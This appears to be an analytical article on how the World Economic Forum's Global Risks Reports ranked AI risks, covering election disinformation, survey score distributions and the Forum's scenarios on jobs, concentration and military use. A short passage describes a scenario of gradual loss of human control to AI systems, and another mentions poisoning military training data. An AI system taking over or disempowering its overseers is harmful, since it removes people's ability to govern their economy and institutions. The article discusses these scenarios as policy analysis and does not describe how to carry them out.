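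*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a reason for the restraint. Influencers, political consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because secret attacks carried legal and reputational risks. If so, the low counts for 2024 depended partly on the law and the fear of embarrassment.

There is less evidence about effects. The Alan Turing Institute found no sign that AI-made disinformation had meaningfully changed the British or European election results, but it did find that people had used AI to stir up hatred of politicians and spread confusion. American intelligence agencies reported in September 2024 that AI was speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on the 2024 elections, but not subtler ones.

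The most famous suspected exception is Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023. Two days before the vote, a fake recording spread online in which the leading pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the election. The candidate lost. Nobody has shown that the recording caused the loss, and Nadal and Jančárik argue that the winner's message already had wide public support. The Forum was collecting responses for its 2024 edition at the time of the election, so some respondents may have had the story in mind.

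Most of this evidence concerns who won, but the Forum worried mainly about whether people would accept the result. Its warning was more accurate on that point. False claims about vote counting, postal ballots and voting machines spread widely around the 2024 American election and could undermine trust in the result. Most used old techniques such as plain text and pictures taken out of context. The Forum was right to expect false claims about elections, but it overestimated how much AI would contribute to them in 2024.

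The counts cover only the first half of the two-year period, and the tools for making fake video and speech have improved since. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this to make little difference, because people mostly accept false claims that fit what they already believe, and better technology doesn't increase the number of people who want such claims. They also note that similar warnings before the 2020 American election did not come true. Their argument is plausible for fakes that people scroll past, but it has been tested less on chatbots that can hold a conversation.

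## Adverse outcomes of AI, low on the two-year list and high on the ten-year list

Adverse outcomes of AI technologies ranked near the bottom of the two-year list and near the top of the ten-year list in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions. In each edition, this risk rose more places between the two lists than any other.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year list | 29th of 34 | 31st of 33 | 30th of 33 |
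| Ten-year list | 6th | 6th | 5th |
| Places climbed | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| Current-year list | Not an option | 13th | 8th |

The item covers negative consequences, intended or not, of "advances in AI and related technological capabilities (including generative AI)" for people, businesses, ecosystems or economies. The World Economic Forum introduced this wording in 2024 and has kept it since. Unlike most definitions on the list, this one has no examples, so respondents had to decide whether it meant biased hiring software, mass unemployment or machines that escape human control.

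The Forum gave AI its own entry in 2024. The frontier technologies left in the old item ranked last on the two-year list and only 24th on the ten-year list, which suggests that AI had worried people more than the rest of the item.

### The scores behind the ranks

In the 2026 edition, the World Economic Forum gave adverse outcomes of AI an average severity score of 3.50 over two years and 5.28 over ten. The ten-year score was 5.3 in 2024, so long-term concern barely changed. AI rose from sixth to fifth on the ten-year list in 2026 only because natural resource shortages fell from fourth to sixth.

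The 2024 edition shows how respondents spread their ratings, with 7 the most severe:

| Rating | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over two years | 5% | 7% | 16% | 20% | 23% | 21% | 8% |
| Over ten years | 27% | 24% | 22% | 13% | 8% | 4% | 2% |

About half of the respondents rated AI 3 or lower over two years, and about half rated it 6 or 7 over ten. The two-year ratings average roughly 3.6, only 1.1 points below first-ranked misinformation, and the 27 risks ranked between them fall within that fairly narrow gap. The rank of 29th therefore makes AI look less harmful than respondents thought it was.

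The climb in rank also makes AI look more unusual than it is. Nearly every risk scores higher over ten years than over two, including 33 of the 34 in 2024 and all 33 in 2025. In both 2024 and 2026, the score for biodiversity loss rose more between the two lists than AI's did. Biodiversity loss climbed 24 places in 2026, from 26th to second, and AI climbed one place more because it started lower.

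In the 2026 edition, AI ranked eighth on the current-year list but 30th on the two-year list. For the current-year list, each respondent chose the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis that year, and 4% chose AI. The rankings probably differ because a risk can place high on the current-year list if a few people fear it above everything else, whereas the two-year severity score also counts everyone who rated it low. Four per cent is only about 50 people, and the risk in 13th place had 2%, so a couple of dozen votes could account for AI's rise from 13th to eighth.

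### Why the two horizons differ

In 2024 the World Economic Forum suggested that AI ranked higher over ten years because its effects could become "systemic or even existential" as it spread through economies and political systems. The Forum said AI's two-year rank in 2026 might be low because respondents thought the harm was still some way off, or because they saw it as part of other, more immediate risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation.

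The AI entry overlaps with other risks in the report. Misinformation, cyber insecurity, censorship and surveillance, and armed conflict all have their own entries, and AI could make each of them worse. The definition of the unemployment item also mentions displacement due to automation.

A survey respondent might expect AI to make false information and hacking much worse in the next two years but to do little other damage. They might rate misinformation 6 and cyber insecurity 5. They could reasonably rate AI 6, because it worsens both problems, or 2, because they have already counted those problems elsewhere. If half the people with this view chose each rating, AI would average 4 and rank below both narrower risks, even though they all expected AI to cause the damage.

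Overlap alone can't explain the gap between the horizons, though, because the same narrower items are on the ten-year list, where AI comes fifth. Respondents would also have to believe that AI's later harms will be larger, or of a kind that no other item covers, such as people losing control of AI systems. Either belief again implies that the worst is some way off.

Two other results also favour distance over overlap. For the 2026 edition, the Forum asked for the first time about the outlook for whole categories of risk. Technology's was relatively good over two years, with 32% of respondents expecting it to be calm or stable, but only 18% expected that over ten years. The technological category includes misinformation and cyber insecurity as well as AI, so respondents had no reason to leave those harms out of their answer. But it does not include war or unemployment, so this is only a partial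 test.

The other result comes from the 2024 survey, in which the Forum asked anyone who gave a risk the top rating of 7 what worried them about it. The answers are probably the source of the main concerns about AI that the Forum reported that year, which included misinformation, job losses, cyberattacks and the use of AI in weapons. These all overlap with other items in the survey, so at least some respondents counted these harms under AI as well. But people who gave AI a 7 were probably the least likely to have left out harms that other items cover, so their answers are little evidence about the people who gave it a 2.

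AI probably ranks higher on the ten-year list mainly because respondents expect its harms to come later, while overlap with other risks may lower its score on both lists. The Forum could test this by randomly dividing its respondents and asking one half to rate all the harm AI might do, including through false information, cyberattacks, war and unemployment. The other half would rate only the harm that no other item covers. If respondents think AI's harms are distant, both halves should give low two-year ratings. If they have been counting those harms under other risks, the first half should give much higher ratings than the second.

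### The Forum's accounts of what could go wrong

The ranking does not show which of AI's possible harms respondents feared. The Forum's 2024 summary of their concerns also included bias, the use of AI in critical decisions, and artificial general intelligence, a system that could learn any task a human can, but it did not give the number of people who raised each one. The chapters on AI in the 2024 and 2026 editions are more specific. However, they present scenarios that the Forum developed with help from specialists, and Zahidi wrote that the 2026 edition examines "worst-case scenarios", so the chapters are not a list of what respondents expect.

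The 2024 chapter, "AI in charge", is largely about power. The World Economic Forum pointed out that a few companies controlled most of the supply chain. Nvidia, for example, had 95% of the market for the graphics chips used in machine learning. If many banks and public services relied on the same few AI models or cloud provider, one weakness could affect all of them. The Forum also worried that companies and governments would put profit and national security ahead of the public interest, and that poorer countries would miss many of the benefits. It acknowledged that regulation could concentrate the market further, because a licensing system for advanced AI might protect the companies that already dominate.

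The same chapter describes the military use of AI as a severe risk. An AI system might mistake a routine show of strength, such as fighter jets flying close to a border, for the start of an attack. The danger would be greatest with nuclear weapons, where governments might be tempted to use AI because it can decide faster than people. The Forum also warned that AI tools could help people without technical training to design biological weapons.

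In 2025 AI had its lowest two-year rank, 31st, and the Global Risks Report had no chapter devoted to it. The report discussed AI mainly in chapters on polarisation and biotechnology. Even so, the World Economic Forum disagreed with its respondents about the near term. It described technological risks as still "under the radar" and warned against complacency because AI was changing quickly and spreading widely.

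The 2026 report again gave AI its own chapter, "AI at large", which began with jobs. The World Economic Forum cited two very different estimates. Its own employment research projected 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost ones worldwide by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. Axios reported a warning in May 2025 that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. In the chapter's worst case, which is closer to the second estimate, productivity and unemployment both rise, the gains go mainly to owners of capital and highly skilled workers, and cities that depend on office work decline as old industrial towns did.

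The Forum then asked what would happen to people who no longer had work. It suggested that a guaranteed income might pay their bills without giving them a sense of purpose. As evidence, it cited a review which found that unemployment is linked to somewhat higher risks of depression and anxiety, even in countries with welfare states, and that finding work again reduces those risks. The review is useful evidence about people who lose their jobs while most others keep theirs, but it is less clear that its findings would apply to a society in which being out of work was normal.

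The military section repeats the concern about accidental escalation and adds new ways it could happen. An enemy could secretly corrupt the data used to train a military system, or fake an order from a commander. Keeping a human in charge may not solve the problem, because people under pressure can trust a machine too much or notice only the outputs that confirm what they already believe.

The Forum called a loss of control to AI systems "the ultimate threat to societies". In its scenario, AI systems would gradually take over tasks that people used to do, and people would lose influence over the economy, culture and government as a result. This would not require a sudden breakthrough or a hostile machine. The Forum took the argument from a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose subtitle refers to "systemic existential risks". The Forum added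 that companies might stop understanding their own systems if they used AI to develop more AI.

Despite the strong language, loss of control takes up only two paragraphs of an eight-page chapter, far less than jobs or military uses. The Forum did not estimate how likely it was. AI's fifth place does not show that experts fear losing control of it, because the survey groups all adverse outcomes of AI into one item. Some respondents may have been thinking of loss of control and others of unemployment.

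### Who worries about AI

Concern about AI varies between groups of respondents. In the 2024 edition, people from business and government ranked adverse outcomes of AI fifth over ten years, while academics ranked them ninth. A year later, academics were the only one of the five main groups to leave them out of their top ten. The academic group covers every subject, and few of its members are likely to study AI, so its lower ranking offers little reassurance.

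In 2025 AI was among the top five ten-year risks in only two of the eight regions for which the World Economic Forum published results: the Middle East and Northern Africa, and South-Eastern Asia. Those two regions had only about 50 respondents each, so their results are rough. AI was not in the top five for Northern America, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

Marsh McLennan's public comments sometimes treated AI as a cause of other risks. At the 2024 launch, for instance, Carolina Klint warned about deepfakes and AI-driven misinformation, which the survey covers separately from "adverse outcomes of AI". Her listeners could easily have missed that respondents ranked AI's other harms near the bottom of the two-year list.

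Business leaders in the separate Executive Opinion Survey seem more concerned about AI in the near future. In the results published in the 2026 edition, AI was among the top five national risks in 20 of 116 economies and first in three, including Germany and Kuwait. It was second in Ghana and third in Indonesia. Geoeconomic confrontation, which led the global two-year list, made the top five in only 16 economies.

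These executives considered the same two-year period as the respondents who ranked AI 30th, but they answered between March and June 2025, before the other survey began, and only about their own countries. They also chose five threats instead of rating every one, which again favors a risk that a minority fears strongly. Still, their answers are a reason to doubt that people everywhere see AI's harms as distant. In Germany, more executives chose AI than an economic downturn.

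### Checking the two-year rank against events

The two-year list in the 2026 edition extends to 2028, so it is too early to compare it fully with events. Events will also be an imperfect test because the Forum does not say how much damage a score of 3 or 4 represents, so no single event could show that AI's score of 3.50 was right or wrong.

If criminals used AI in a major cyberattack, for example, respondents might have expected it but counted it under cyber insecurity, which ranked sixth over two years. If AI pushed up unemployment, they might have expected that too and counted it under unemployment, which ranked 13th. Tests of AI systems are even less direct evidence, because they measure what a system can do, not how much damage people will do with it. But they could weaken one possible reason for a low rating, the belief that AI will not be capable of serious harm for several years.
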